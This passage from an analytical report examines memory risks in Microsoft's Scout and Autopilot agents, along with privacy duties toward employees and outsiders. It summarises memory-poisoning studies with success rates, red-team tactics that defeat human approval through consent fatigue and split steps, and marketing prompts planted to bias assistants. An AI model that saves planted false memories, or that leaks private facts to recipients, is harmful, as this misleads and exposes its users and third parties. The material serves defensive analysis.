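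*MemPoison* (2026), a test of ten agents, found that memory systems built on summarized notes were less vulnerable to false information than systems that stored text intact, though still vulnerable. False information that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than false information in the user's own input. Scout's sub-agents create a similar path for false information. If one of them researches printers on the web and returns a report, the report has to keep its external tag when it is passed back.

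The summary also stays in session history. If Scout finds it there a month later, the address may look like something Scout established itself. Microsoft does not explain whether material in old conversations keeps its tags.

### Tests of false memories in other agents

Nobody appears to have published an outside test of whether Scout resists false memories or keeps private facts out of its messages. The closest evidence comes from the study by Dash and colleagues, which tested two open-source agents, Hermes and OpenClaw (Scout's stated basis).

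The researchers wrote 3,240 test cases, most of them set in ordinary work such as email, calendars, chat and web browsing. In each one, the agent came across misleading text while doing a task for a user. The researchers then checked whether the agent had saved the false information. If it had, they opened a new session, asked the agent a related question and checked whether the memory affected its answer.

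| Result | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saved the false memory | 34% | 67% |
| A saved false memory affected a later session | 17% | 65% |
| Both happened, as a share of all cases | about 5% | about 43% |

The last row is calculated from the paper's results for each type of attack. A success rate of one in twenty is still a risk, because an agent that reads hundreds of outside messages a week gives an attacker many chances.

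For email, chat and web pages, the researchers labelled the misleading text as external and told the agent not to trust it. This resembles the first part of Scout's defense, and it did not stop the attacks. The study had no comparison without the labels, so it doesn't show how much they helped. It also did not test a confirmation step like Scout's.

Dash and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the agents to how freely they use memory. Hermes saved more and loaded its memories into every new session, whereas OpenClaw looked them up only when it decided to search. OpenClaw's more recent documentation describes memory files that load automatically, so its lower figures may not hold for current versions. The researchers also criticize vague rules such as saving "relevant or important" information, and Microsoft describes Scout's rule in similar terms.

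False statements that read like ordinary facts were the hardest to detect. The best of four existing detectors caught 84 percent of the attacks with telltale wording but only about 43 percent of the ones without it. The fake message about artwork would probably be in the second group. OpenClaw was more cautious and saved only 8 percent of the plausible false facts, while Hermes saved 65 percent.

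Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, and results can differ greatly between models. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) made 700 test cases by pairing false memories with realistic documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory up to 99.8 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved it in only 15 of the 200 cases meant to change an agent's actions.

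In one version of the experiment, attacks went all the way from document to changed behavior in 41 to 74 percent of conversation tests. An automated search had refined these attacks, so they were more persuasive than most misleading emails would be. How vulnerable Scout's users are may depend on the model they choose.

Accurate memories can offer some protection. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o-mini fell to 25 percent when the agent already had correct, relevant memories. A manager who has told Scout the printer's real address may therefore be safer than one who hasn't, although GPT-4o-mini is a much older and weaker model than the ones Scout uses.

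False information can also spread to other memories after an agent saves it. *MemoryDojo* (November 2026) found traces of planted information outside the original memory in all five memory systems it tested, including one called Memora, presumably the design by Microsoft's researchers. If Scout behaves the same way, the manager would have to look for related entries after deleting the false one.

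### Microsoft's own security research

Microsoft knew about this problem well before it released Scout. Its *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) announced a guide that included a case study on poisoning an agent's memory. On 4 June 2026, two days after the Scout launch, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, reported on a year of testing agents in real use.

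Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that the team saw memory poisoning "at high frequency", often combined with instructions hidden in outside content. The article gives no success rates and does not name the systems, so it is not evidence about Scout in particular.

Its most worrying finding for Scout is that the team defeated human approval of actions more consistently than any other safeguard. One reason was consent fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them because they see so many. Attackers also split a harmful action into small steps, none of which clearly needed review.

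Scout's final defense against false memories is to ask the user, but people can become less careful after approving many requests. A manager who has approved thirty harmless drafts since Monday may not check the address on the next one. If the user has chosen "Always allow", Scout might not ask at all. Microsoft does not explain whether Scout still asks about a memory from outside content when the user has already approved that type of action.

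Microsoft recommends basing approval prompts on the action itself, because the agent's description could mislead the user. Scout's previews of emails and shell commands partly follow this advice. Users can also track the approvals they have waived, since screenshots from A Guide to Cloud show a count of the permission rules in force on the settings page. The blogger suggests checking it every week.

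Some real attempts at memory poisoning come from marketing departments. For *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), Microsoft security researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 prompts from 31 companies that tried to make AI assistants remember a business as a trusted source or recommend it. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. The researchers did not measure how many attempts worked, and success varied by assistant and over time.

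These prompts were behind buttons that offered to summarize a page, and clicking one entered the company's text as if the user had typed it. There is no evidence that Scout accepts such links. But pasting a prompt from a website into Scout creates the same provenance problem, because the text arrives in the user's own message and Scout has little basis for tagging it as external.

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* showed that outside content could plant false memories in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a related product. The flaw was reported as fixed in December 2025. The author, an outside researcher, recommends that an assistant suggest a memory and wait before saving it unless the user clearly asked for it, but Scout saves memories without being asked.

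By June, Microsoft had described several protections for Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory. Software removes malicious text before Copilot saves anything, a check compares an explicit request to save a memory with what the user intended, and an audit log records each update. Scout's documentation mentions none of these. Scout may use some of them anyway, but an organization cannot count on that.

### What Scout might tell other people

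Jakob Werner was also concerned that an agent could reveal private information. In the Command Line conversation, he said that if he sent his agent to a colleague, "it shouldn't tell you everything about me." He gave the example of an agent that cancels a meeting and sends its owner's personal information to everyone on the email thread. Microsoft also quotes him as saying that such risks need to be contained without restricting the agent so much that it becomes useless.

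Werner's first example fits the agent that Microsoft announced for Teams better than the June desktop app, where only the manager types requests. His second example could happen in either, because the desktop app sends email and calendar responses on the manager's behalf.

Suppose a supplier proposes a call at nine, and the manager tells Scout to decline. The reply only needs to say, "I'm not available at nine, but I could do eleven." If Scout remembers that the manager takes a child to school at that hour, it could add this to sound considerate. The message would be true and would go to the right person. Every permission check would pass, because Scout is allowed to read the memory and the manager is allowed to email the supplier.

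To prevent this, Scout has to judge which facts are suitable for each reader. The manager's assistant can be told about the school run, but the supplier doesn't need to know. Microsoft describes tags that record where a memory came from, but none that record who may learn it. In an ordinary conversation, the main safeguard is the preview, where the manager can delete the extra sentence before approving the email. This is easy in a two-line reply but harder in a ten-page report that Scout has attached.

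A false memory can also cause a leak. If Scout relies on the fake address, it will send unreleased artwork to a stranger while appearing to do what the manager wants. In June, Microsoft described a hypothetical case in which a planted memory gives an attacker every update to a user's schedule.

Administrators can use the `BrowserEgressBlockedOrigins` policy to stop Scout's browser from reaching chosen websites, such as public file-sharing services, according to A Guide to Cloud. The list of blocked sites is empty by default, and the policy does not restrict email.

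### Heartbeat's privacy rules

Heartbeat works while the manager is away, so nobody can correct a draft. Microsoft reduces the risk of a leak with two rules: outgoing emails and Teams messages "use only generic content - never private data", and heartbeat skips any action that would normally need approval.

Under the first rule, heartbeat might tell a colleague that the manager is busy at two o'clock without adding that the manager is in a budget review. Microsoft gives no examples and does not define "generic" or "private".

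The second rule should usually make the first unnecessary, because sending an email normally requires approval and heartbeat should therefore not send one. The first rule, about generic content, matters mainly when the user has removed that protection, perhaps by choosing "Always allow" for a type of message or by changing heartbeat's permissions. Microsoft lets users customize those permissions and calls the policy "typically more restrictive", so the protection can differ between users. It is unclear whether users can also turn off the rule about generic content.

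Skipping an action is more dependable than withholding a private fact, because the app can block the action. Deciding whether a sentence is private takes judgment, and sentences that look harmless can reveal more than they state. "Unavailable every Thursday at three until March" contains no medical information, but a colleague might guess that the manager is having medical treatment. A reply can also confirm a private fact just by answering a question about it.

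The rule covers only email and Teams, not text that heartbeat enters into a website or files it saves in a folder the manager shares with others. Automations have their own permissions, and A Guide to Cloud describes each automation as a stored prompt that runs without approval each time. The heartbeat log shows the manager what Scout did, but only afterward, when a recipient may already have read the message.

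Neither rule prevents a false memory from affecting work that stays inside the app. If Scout has wrongly learned that messages from the printing company are never urgent, heartbeat could omit a warning about a failed print run from its report. Neither rule would apply, because heartbeat would send nothing and need no approval. The manager can reduce this risk by naming the senders that matter in the heartbeat prompt. Having heartbeat report only to the manager can limit leaks.

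## Privacy and workplace objections at launch

The project manager chose to install Scout, but the people whose emails it reads had no say. The employer, which had to approve the app first, may have its own reasons for wanting to know what Scout remembers. Journalists raised some of the objections in the week of the launch. Others come from data protection regulators writing about AI agents in general. No regulator, union or works council appears to have commented publicly on Scout itself.

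### What an employer could learn

The broadest objection is about access to data. According to a summary of Vigliarolo's *Microsoft announces Autopilot AI agents starting with Scout, moving beyond Copilot assistance*, always-on agents constantly monitor what users do, and their need for extensive data access raises questions of trust and privacy. Walker (2026) went further in *Leak Reveals Microsoft Wants Its AI To Be 'Addictive'*, written for Kotaku, claiming that Scout reads people's email, conversations, browsing history and private documents to train its algorithm. Microsoft's FAQ contradicts the claim about training. Walker's description of what Scout can access is more accurate, although Microsoft's list of sources mentions the browser but not browsing history.

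Omar Shahine, who leads Scout, told WIRED that "your company essentially hires your assistant" (Rogers, 2026, *Meet Microsoft Scout, Your AI Coworker That Never Logs Off*). He was explaining the benefit of an assistant that keeps working when its user stops, but the remark also accurately describes who is in charge. The employer pays for Scout, sets its policies and controls the OneDrive where its memories are stored. A human secretary also works for the company, but the secretary's boss can ask them not to write something down.

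Employers can usually search work email and files already, so the main new material Scout gives them is what employees type to it. For example, a manager might ask Scout to find a free hour for a job interview, or to soften an angry message to the head of department that the manager then decides not to send. Both requests would be in the session history, which Scout keeps indefinitely by default, even though neither would appear in the sent mail.

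Scout can also do the tedious work of compiling a record. Shahine had his agent search all his data and keep an updated list of every promise he made to other people or they made to him. He uses the list as reminders, but a department head could use the same kind of list to count how often each person kept their word. The emails already existed, but hardly anyone would have had time to go through them all.

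Preferences also reveal more when they are collected from many employees. Shahine told Scout to protect dinner with his family, so it flags meetings at that hour and suggests other times to colleagues. An employer with similar notes from 500 employees could see who is unavailable in the evening, and perhaps who has children.

There is no evidence that any employer has used Scout this way, and doing so would mean searching employees' OneDrive folders for the memories.

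At launch, Microsoft answered objections mostly with controls over the agent, such as its separate identity. NYWICI's *Your AI Colleague Just Clocked In (And It Never Logs Off)* quotes Shahine saying Scout is "managed like an employee", with the same audit model as a human. Rogers also reported that Microsoft was building tools for administrators to track everything agents do.

Those are reasonable answers to the fear that an agent will misbehave or that an attacker will take it over, but they don't help an employee who is worried about the employer. Scout works for one person all day, so a fuller record of its actions also shows more of what that person did. The launch post doesn't limit how an employer may use that record.

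*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), lists profiling of an agent's users among the threats that arise from authorized processing, without a security breach. Its suggested measures include replacing users' names with pseudonyms. An employer could also ban searches of Scout's data to judge performance, put the rule in writing, and tell employees about it before the pilot starts.

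Employee consent would not settle the matter in Europe, where regulators rarely accept it as freely given because employers have so much power over employees. In any case, Microsoft asks for the administrator's agreement, not the employee's. An employee can still decline to install Scout, but this offers little protection if the employer starts to expect everyone to work at the pace of colleagues who have it.

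### People whose messages Scout reads

The printing company's sales representative writes to the manager that she is having an operation and a colleague will handle the order until May. Scout might save "Printing contact on sick leave until May," which the manager would find useful. But the representative was only explaining a delay to one customer, and she has no way of knowing that Scout saved the information.

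The journalists who covered the launch seem to have paid little attention to this problem, but it is present in Shahine's own example, since a list of promises that other people made contains information about those people. He also told Rogers that the sales organization was probably the largest and fastest-growing group of Scout users inside Microsoft, and salespeople's work involves corresponding with people outside the company.

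A fair reply is that business contacts have always kept notes on each other, and that the email stays in the mailbox whether or not Scout reads it. European law doesn't generally require the representative's consent for that, because a company can rely on other legal grounds, such as a legitimate interest in dealing with its suppliers. So her lack of consent does not by itself make the memory unlawful.

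But Scout's note differs from one in a notebook. The manager didn't decide to write it, it can outlast the email it came from, and it may go to an outside model provider each time Scout recalls it. This one also concerns her health, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most information. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, warns that AI agents may use or infer such sensitive data unintentionally, have purposes that are too broad, or process more personal information than a task needs.

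The employer is mainly responsible for data protection. The ICO writes that organizations remain responsible for it in the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems. Under the GDPR, the employer would normally be the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and its suppliers would be processors, which handle the data on its behalf. The Spanish guidance says these roles need specific analysis when an agent uses outside services, according to *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* (Iglesias, 2026). The controller has to document where the data goes and what role each company plays. For Scout, those companies include GitHub and whichever company runs the chosen model.

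Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* states that an organization must tell people about an agent when the agent brings in new recipients of their data, changes how long the organization keeps it, makes new automated decisions or sends data to new countries. The table applies this duty and the other main ones to Scout as Microsoft documented it in June.

| Duty | What the employer has to do | What makes it difficult with Scout |
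|---|---|---|
| Define a purpose | Decide what Scout may store about people, and why | Scout chooses what is important enough to save |
| Inform people | Update privacy notices, including who receives the data | The recipients can change when a user picks another model |
| Limit storage | Set a period and delete the data when it ends | Conversations stay indefinitely by default, and memories have no documented expiry date |
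| Honor individual rights | Find, correct or delete a person's data, including in memories and logs | Copies may be in OneDrive, on laptops and at GitHub |
| Assess the impact | Judge the risks before starting, if they are likely to be high | The preview keeps changing |

Storage limits may be the hardest of these to reconcile with an agent that is meant to grow more useful by remembering. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* reports that the AEPD wants clear rules on what an agent may store, why and for how long, and discusses data kept "just in case" as part of the compliance risk. The AEPD's measures include strict retention periods, filtering what goes into memory and turning memory storage off. Scout has no documented switch for turning memory off, so an employer that doesn't want it to remember outsiders can only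 ask employees to keep deleting those entries, or do without Scout.

French authorities reached a similar view in a note of 20 July 2026. According to the policy newsletter DPA (2026), which is unrelated to Microsoft's contract of the same initials, the note found that persistent memory may affect how the principles of purpose limitation, data minimization, transparency and storage limitation apply.

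The AEPD's document is guidance, but it covers agents in general and doesn't assess any particular use. The ICO's report is not formal guidance, as Mondaq's *ICO tech futures report agentic AI* points out. Martin, Coulouvrat and Helloco (2026), in *The French National Data Protection Authority and the AI and Digital Council*, call the French note exploratory. The underlying duties come from the GDPR and its British counterpart, which bind employers whatever the status of these documents.

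In a draft impact assessment for its own trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the ICO limited the pilot to about 30 users in close contact with a project team, and planned to revise the assessment before any wider rollout (ICO, 2024). At the time, Copilot mostly answered questions and drafted text, so an agent that saves memories unasked and works in the background deserves at least as much care.

Microsoft answers this objection only indirectly, in its FAQ, where it promises to support access and deletion requests and says that saved memories are covered by the customer's contract. These commitments help the employer meet its obligations, but they don't inform the sales representative that Scout has read her email, and Microsoft cannot take over the employer's duty to tell her.

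### The plan to "make people addicted"

On launch day, 404 Media published *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant* (Koebler and Maiberg, 2026), about an internal Microsoft strategy document called "ClawPilot: Overview and Plan with Project Lobster". According to the article, the document described "Three phases from addictive app to agentic platform", the first of which was titled "Make people addicted."

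The plan under that title was to keep shipping the desktop app, attract more users and build up the skills and tools that make people "depend on it daily". This was already happening, according to the document. In later phases, Microsoft would connect the app to other AI tools and eventually add features.

The document named Shahine and Jakob Werner as its authors and included a note that they had "co-created" it with AI and that a human had verified every sentence. An AI model may have suggested the word "addicted", but the note is evidence that a person had read it.

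The rest of the document, as Koebler and Maiberg describe it, reads like an ordinary product plan for an app. The intended users were people in finance, legal, HR and similar jobs who "will never open a terminal", the text window where programmers type commands. More than 1,000 employees were using the app, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Shahine reported "Daily Usage with High Retention" among them.

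Two employees who spoke to 404 Media anonymously disagreed about the wording. One found it "very troubling" and said no product should make addiction part of its strategy. The other suggested that all big technology companies want their software to be addictive, and joked that luckily Microsoft was rather bad at it.

Before publishing, the reporters asked Microsoft specifically about the phrase, and Microsoft sent them a link to the launch announcement, according to 404 Media's *Satya Nadella 'Not Sure' Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI*. Two days later, The Information obtained a message from Nadella to staff, which went to about 50 top engineers, according to The Decoder's *Satya Nadella publicly torches a VP's plan to make Microsoft's AI agent*. Nadella called addiction "absolutely a non goal" and wrote that Microsoft was doing the opposite. He said he was not sure what the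 document was, and suggested that whoever was writing and leaking it might want to work elsewhere. 404 Media replied that its first article had already named the document's authors, one of whom ran the product.

Microsoft also gave Android Authority a statement, quoted in *Microsoft literally wants to 'make people addicted' to AI* (2026). The company described Scout as a way to help people get tasks done, "not encouraging dependency", and added, "Our goal isn't more screen time. It's more time back." It promised people "clear choice and control" in how they used Scout.

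Microsoft clearly rejected the goal, from the chief executive down. It did not explain what Shahine and Werner had meant, or whether it had changed the plan. It also gave no measure for checking that Scout avoids encouraging dependency. Android Authority found the statement hard to reconcile with the document.

McCall (2026), in *Microsoft Announces Scout, an Always-On AI Agent for Teams*, read "addicted" charitably, as candid shorthand for becoming part of people's daily routine, which every software company wants. Walker argued in Kotaku that the word plainly meant "dependent", so a reply about screen time missed the point. This criticism of the reply is a little unfair, because the reply also denied encouraging dependency. But Walker is probably right about the meaning, since the document explains the phase in terms of daily dependence.

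Screen time is also a poor measure of how much Microsoft gains from an agent. Battelle Media's *Should AI Be Addictive?* (2026) treats the language of addiction as a proxy for the advertising business, which profits from attention, and notes that Microsoft has the smallest advertising business of the big technology companies. Scout instead earns money by using GitHub Copilot credits, including through a heartbeat that runs every fifteen minutes, even when nobody is looking at the screen. Microsoft could therefore benefit from heavier use of Scout even if it gave people more time back.

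### Telling usefulness from dependence

High daily use could mean several things, and only some of them should worry anyone. The manager's Monday report can serve as a test.

If Scout is useful, the report takes less time or comes out better, and the manager would choose Scout again even if every rival agent were equally well set up. The manager can also become dependent on Scout, so that the work suffers when it is unavailable. After a year of automatic reports, the manager might no longer know where half the figures come from, or which promises to suppliers are still open. Depending on Scout differs from depending on a calendar, which few people regret, because Scout also decides what matters in last week's email.

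Addiction would mean that the manager keeps using Scout compulsively, despite harm and wanting to stop. Nobody has published evidence of this among Scout's users. Addiction also seems less likely with an agent that works in the background than with an app built to hold attention.

Scout already has a user's skills, automations and preferences, and the effort of moving them can keep people with it when they would prefer another agent. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rival would save the manager ten minutes a week more than Scout does, but that switching would take eight hours. The manager would need 48 weeks to recover that time, or 12 weeks if a good export file cut the move to two hours.

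The pilot figures in the leaked document can't distinguish between these explanations. Microsoft could learn more by switching Scout off for volunteers for two weeks and seeing which tasks they could no longer do well, or by counting how many people who tried a rival came back only because of the setup work.

Walker's larger worry is that companies will make users dependent and then charge them far more, citing recent price rises for programmers who use Claude and Copilot. With Scout, the employer pays, and a company whose employees have written several hundred skills would lose more by leaving than any one employee would, so it might tolerate a larger increase. *Microsoft wants users to be addicted to Scout, their AI personal assistant* (2026), on the blog disassociated, also compares Scout with Windows, whose users, it argues, became dependent through a long series of lock-ins. The preview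 had no separate charge in June, so any prediction that Microsoft will raise Scout's price is a guess.

### Changing jobs

Microsoft's launch material doesn't discuss who is entitled to Scout's memory when an employee leaves for another company, and no critic seems to have pressed the question. If a manager leaves after a year, for example, that memory could include when the manager likes to meet, how the reports should look, what the printing company charges and who at the supplier is ill.

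The employer physically controls the saved memories because they are in its OneDrive, but that doesn't mean it owns everything in them. Data protection law doesn't assign ownership of personal information. It gives the manager a right to ask for a copy of the information about them, and a narrower right, called portability, to receive data in a form that another service can use. Portability covers only data the person provided, and only if the organization processes it on the basis of consent or a contract. A preference the manager told Scout, such as "No meetings before ten", might qualify, but a conclusion Scout drew from the manager's declined invitations probably would not. If the employer relies on its legitimate interests instead, the portability right doesn't apply to either.

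One exported file could contain entries that call for quite different treatment:

| Memory | Should it go to the new employer? |
|---|---|
| "User does not take meetings before 10:00" | Yes, it describes only the manager |
| "User prefers reports that begin with decisions" | Usually yes, as a general working habit |
| "Launch printing agreed at €48,000" | No, it is confidential business information |
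| "Printing contact on sick leave until May" | No, it is sensitive information about someone else |

The export button that A Guide to Cloud found makes no such distinctions, as far as anyone has documented. A manager who takes the whole file may breach a duty of confidentiality, but an employer that forbids all exports stops the manager from taking even the record of harmless habits. Exporting only preferences would avoid much of this problem, and Scout's category labels might make that possible, although a preference can also name a customer. For now, the safest method is to copy the personal entries by hand and type them into the next agent.

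Skills are technically easier to move because they are plain text, and another agent that accepts written instructions could probably follow them. But many employment contracts give the employer the rights to material employees write for their jobs, so the manager may have to write the report skill again from memory. Cloud sync doesn't solve this, because A Guide to Cloud describes it as a way to build context across devices, and nothing suggests that it carries memories from one organization's tenant to another's.

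The old employer still has its copy of the memories and might want to give it to the manager's successor. A sensible human assistant hired by the company would stay on and tell the new boss about the printer's prices but not the school run. Microsoft documents no way to hand over some memories and withhold others. Giving them to the successor would also change their purpose, because Scout saved them to help the manager. Under the Spanish guidance, as Linklaters explains it, an organization has to inform people when it uses an agent to process their data for a new purpose. The employer should therefore tell the manager about any such plan, ideally while the manager can still open the Memories panel and delete what they don't want the successor to read.

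## Memory in Autopilot, Microsoft's later cloud agent

The project manager might need to move Scout's memories even without changing jobs. On 17 November 2026, Microsoft began giving Frontier customers access to Autopilot, a cloud agent that does much of what the company had promised Scout would do. Autopilot is still at an early stage. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 new features at that week's conference, only 76 of them generally available, and listed Autopilot among the features that require Frontier access, an extra license or both.

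### From a goal to a plan

Suppose the manager wants help with another product launch, in the spring. Microsoft's 20 November overview describes a setup that takes minutes. The manager selects "Create your Autopilot" in the Copilot app, chooses its appearance, names it (Otto, say) and picks a goal, such as keeping the launch on schedule. Otto then maps the manager's commitments, collaborators and work patterns, proposes a plan, and starts once the manager approves it.

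Scout's June documentation doesn't mention such a map of the user before the first task. A user who approves the plan may not be approving the map. If Otto concludes from old emails that a colleague handles printing, but she changed departments in October, the manager may not notice the mistake until Otto writes to her. The overview doesn't explain whether users can see or correct the map.

Otto then works in the background, using its own cloud computing capacity. It can also operate a web browser on what Microsoft calls a Remote Computer. In Microsoft's example, an Autopilot takes receipts from the inbox, enters them in an expense system and checks with the user before submitting the form.

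Quickenden describes a demonstration at Ignite in which an Autopilot named Sebastian drafted 40 replies to Teams messages, sorted them by priority and queued them for editing. The Scout that Brandom saw in June was also called Sebastian. The name hints at some continuity between the products, but it doesn't show that they share a memory.

### What Autopilot has to retain

To keep a launch on schedule for several weeks, Otto has to keep track of which suppliers it has already chased, what they answered and what the manager has decided since, as well as any preferences. Shackley described Scout's heartbeat as a fresh run of the same instruction each time. An agent with only that instruction might send the printing company the same reminder every morning. Autopilot is supposed to track commitments and follow up on conversations, so it must keep some record of its own work or reconstruct one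 from the messages it has sent.

Quickenden writes that Autopilot can understand a person's priorities and preferences and carries context across conversations, projects and routines. Neither his post nor Microsoft's overview explains how. The overview gives no storage location or retention period for this context, and describes no screen where users can view or delete it. Microsoft does write that Autopilot runs "within your tenant security boundary". An administrator could take this to mean the memories stay in the organization's part of Microsoft 365, but still wouldn't know which folder or mailbox to search.

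When the launch ends, the manager can presumably give Otto a new goal, but Otto may still have months of notes about suppliers, prices and missed deadlines. Some of these would help with the next launch, while others, such as which colleague was slow to reply in February, would be better forgotten.

### Copilot's memory in November 2026

Microsoft has published much more about the memory of Copilot, the app in which people create an Autopilot. *The End of Starting Over* describes this memory as part of Work IQ. Microsoft added custom instructions and saved memories in July 2025, and memories from chat history in March 2026. In November 2026, it began extending memory across Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook, Teams and other apps, so that a person's preference, such as for summaries at the top of a document, can carry over from one app to another.

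Copilot also learns from work people do outside their chats with it. In October, Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization* (2026) reported on an addition called Work Insights, which draws on Teams chats, transcripts and emails.

| Kind of memory | Where it comes from | What the user can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | The user writes them | Change or clear them in the personalization settings |
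| Saved memories | The user asks Copilot to remember something | Review, change or clear them in the same settings |
| Memories from chat history | Copilot infers them from past chats | Turn off the chat history setting, or ask an administrator to delete them |
| Work Insights | Copilot learns from Teams chats, transcripts and emails | Turn Enhanced Personalization on or off |
| Workspace memory | Copilot retains details, preferences and recurring instructions from work in a Workspace | Ask Copilot what it has saved; deletion not documented |

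People have the most control over what they explicitly tell Copilot. Topedia Blog reports that users and administrators can only turn Work Insights on or off, so someone who objects to a single conclusion drawn from an old email has to turn off the whole feature. In June, by contrast, Scout let users delete single memories but had no documented off switch.

Deletion in Copilot can also be reversed. According to support guidance Microsoft had published by June, turning off the chat history setting deletes the memories Copilot has inferred from past chats, but Copilot restores them if the user turns the setting back on within 30 days.

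The employer may keep copies for longer. Asböck (2026) reports in *Microsoft Purview Retention Policies for Copilot Memory* that Purview retention policies keep earlier versions of memories that a user has edited or deleted, for a period set in the policy. If the manager changed "no meetings before ten" to "no meetings before nine", the employer could still have the first version after Copilot stopped using it.

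Enhanced Personalization is on by default, but administrators can turn it off for the whole tenant or for specific people. This gives them direct control over Copilot's memory that none of the known Scout policies offered.

### Does Autopilot share Copilot's memory?

Microsoft does not appear to have answered this publicly, and its descriptions contain evidence for both answers. Microsoft calls Work IQ the layer that "powers Copilot and agents" and lists memory as one of its three basic capabilities. Users also create their Autopilot inside the Copilot app. If the manager had told Copilot for a year to put decisions first, it would be odd for Otto to have no record of that preference.

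But according to the Autopilot overview, plugins connect an Autopilot to Work IQ, as well as to other agents and business services. Such a connection could give Otto search results without the manager's saved memories. Otto also has its own identity, whereas Copilot's personalization settings belong to the manager.

Microsoft has already added a more specialized memory elsewhere in Copilot. Microsoft (2026) announced in its November update that Copilot can retain preferences and recurring instructions from Workspaces, which are shared areas for a team's ongoing work. A plausible guess is that Autopilot combines the two approaches, reading a common profile of the person and keeping its own notes on each project.

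If Otto reads the common profile, clearing a saved memory in Copilot's settings should also change how Otto behaves, and turning off Enhanced Personalization as an administrator might leave it with much less information. These two controls might not affect Otto's own notes, and the new Purview policies for Copilot memory might not cover them either.

A pilot group could partly answer this with a test. A volunteer would ask Copilot Chat to remember an unusual formatting rule, such as ending every report with the word "Tangerine", and then ask Autopilot for a short report without mentioning the rule. If the word appeared, Autopilot had got the rule from Copilot Chat, but it might have found it by searching old chats. The volunteer would then clear the saved memory, keep the chat and ask for another report. If the word disappeared, Autopilot had probably been reading the saved memory.

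### When colleagues talk to someone's Autopilot

People can mention an Autopilot in a Teams thread to have it draft a decision document or book a meeting with the group. Quickenden writes that colleagues can interact with someone's Autopilot "if you wish", so the owner may have some choice over whether they can. Jakob Werner's worry about what his agent might tell a colleague about him now applies to an ordinary use of the product.

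Microsoft writes that Autopilot respects the permissions an organization sets, but several sets of permissions could apply in a group chat. For example, eight people might be discussing the spring launch in Teams when one of the two who aren't allowed to open the purchasing emails asks, "Otto, how much of the printing budget is left?" The manager can read the price, and Otto may have rights of its own, but some of the people who would see the answer have no right to the price.

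The cautious rule would be to post only what everyone in the thread is allowed to see. To follow it, Otto needs a record of where each fact came from and who can open the source. If its memory holds only "printing costs €48,000", with no link to the original email, Otto can't check that email's permissions.

Personal facts such as the school run are harder because no file permission covers them. If Otto answers the thread directly, the manager may not get to correct a draft first.

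Colleagues can also change the information Otto relies on. For example, someone who misread an email might write in the thread that the launch has moved to 3 April. The Autopilot overview describes no equivalent of Scout's external tag. Otto could reasonably accept a colleague's choice of meeting time but should ask the manager before changing the launch date for everyone.

Otto might also save private facts that colleagues mention about themselves. Their Copilot settings presumably don't control Otto's notes, so they would have to ask the manager to delete the entry, assuming the manager can find it.

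A Workspace may be a better place than one person's Autopilot for facts that belong to the whole team, because everyone working there has reason to expect a common record. A screenshot in Microsoft's November update shows Copilot listing the preferences, key decisions and tasks it has saved for a Workspace. Microsoft planned to make the feature available worldwide in December, after releasing it to Frontier customers in November.

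### An identity of its own

An Autopilot has its own identity in Agent 365, as Microsoft promised for Scout in June. It will still be hard to tell the agent's work from the person's when Otto drafts a reply and the manager sends it, because the message presumably comes from the manager even if Otto wrote all of it.

Baeke (2026), in *Autopilots*, describes a document assistant he built on Microsoft's cloud. It belongs to the wider category of agents that Microsoft also calls autopilots. When an organization takes on one of these agents, Microsoft creates a real account for it, with a mailbox, a Teams presence, a human manager and a place in the organization chart. The agent requests permissions, such as reading the mail people send it, but gets none until an administrator consents.

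The Autopilot in the Copilot app does not necessarily have a mailbox as well. If it does, its correspondence could become a second record of the information it had. An investigator who searched only the project manager's mailbox would miss the messages suppliers sent directly to Otto.

According to Microsoft's announcement for Agent 365, giving another company's agent its own identity lets an organization revoke the agent's access, assess its risk and apply rules about when it may sign in. Autopilot's identity should make similar controls possible.

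### The June preview and Autopilot compared

In the table, "not documented" means that Microsoft does not appear to have published an answer by early December 2026.

| | Scout desktop app, June 2026 | Autopilot, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of operation | The user's Windows or Mac computer | The cloud; also managed devices if an administrator allows it |
| Identity | The user's own Microsoft 365 account | The agent's own identity in Agent 365 |
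| Memory store | The user's OneDrive | Not documented |
| Model processing | GitHub Copilot, and possibly outside providers; several Microsoft 365 protections do not apply | Not documented |
| User controls | Approve actions; view and delete memories; no documented way to turn memory off | Set the name, goals and routines; approve the plan and some actions; memory controls not documented |
| Administrator controls | Frontier, Intune, attestation and licenses; Purview search of OneDrive; no documented policy for turning memory off | Access, location of sessions and automatic approval; reports on use and spending; memory controls not documented |

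Several limits of the June app no longer apply. Autopilot doesn't depend on the manager's computer staying on, and it doesn't have to act under the manager's account. Administrators also have a central page for handling access requests and viewing spending, the most active groups, and the tools and models that Autopilots use most. Restricting sessions to the cloud should avoid one of Scout's weaknesses, storing automation instructions on each laptop. Allowing sessions on managed devices might bring that weakness back.

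How prompts reach the AI model remains a concern. Spataro writes that Copilot users can choose models from OpenAI or Anthropic, within their organization's policies. The reports on Autopilot include its top AI models, so it evidently uses more than one. Neither source establishes whether Autopilot's prompts go through GitHub, how long any provider keeps them, or whether sensitivity labels still apply there. An organization shouldn't assume that moving the agent to Microsoft's cloud has either removed Scout's exceptions or left them all in place.

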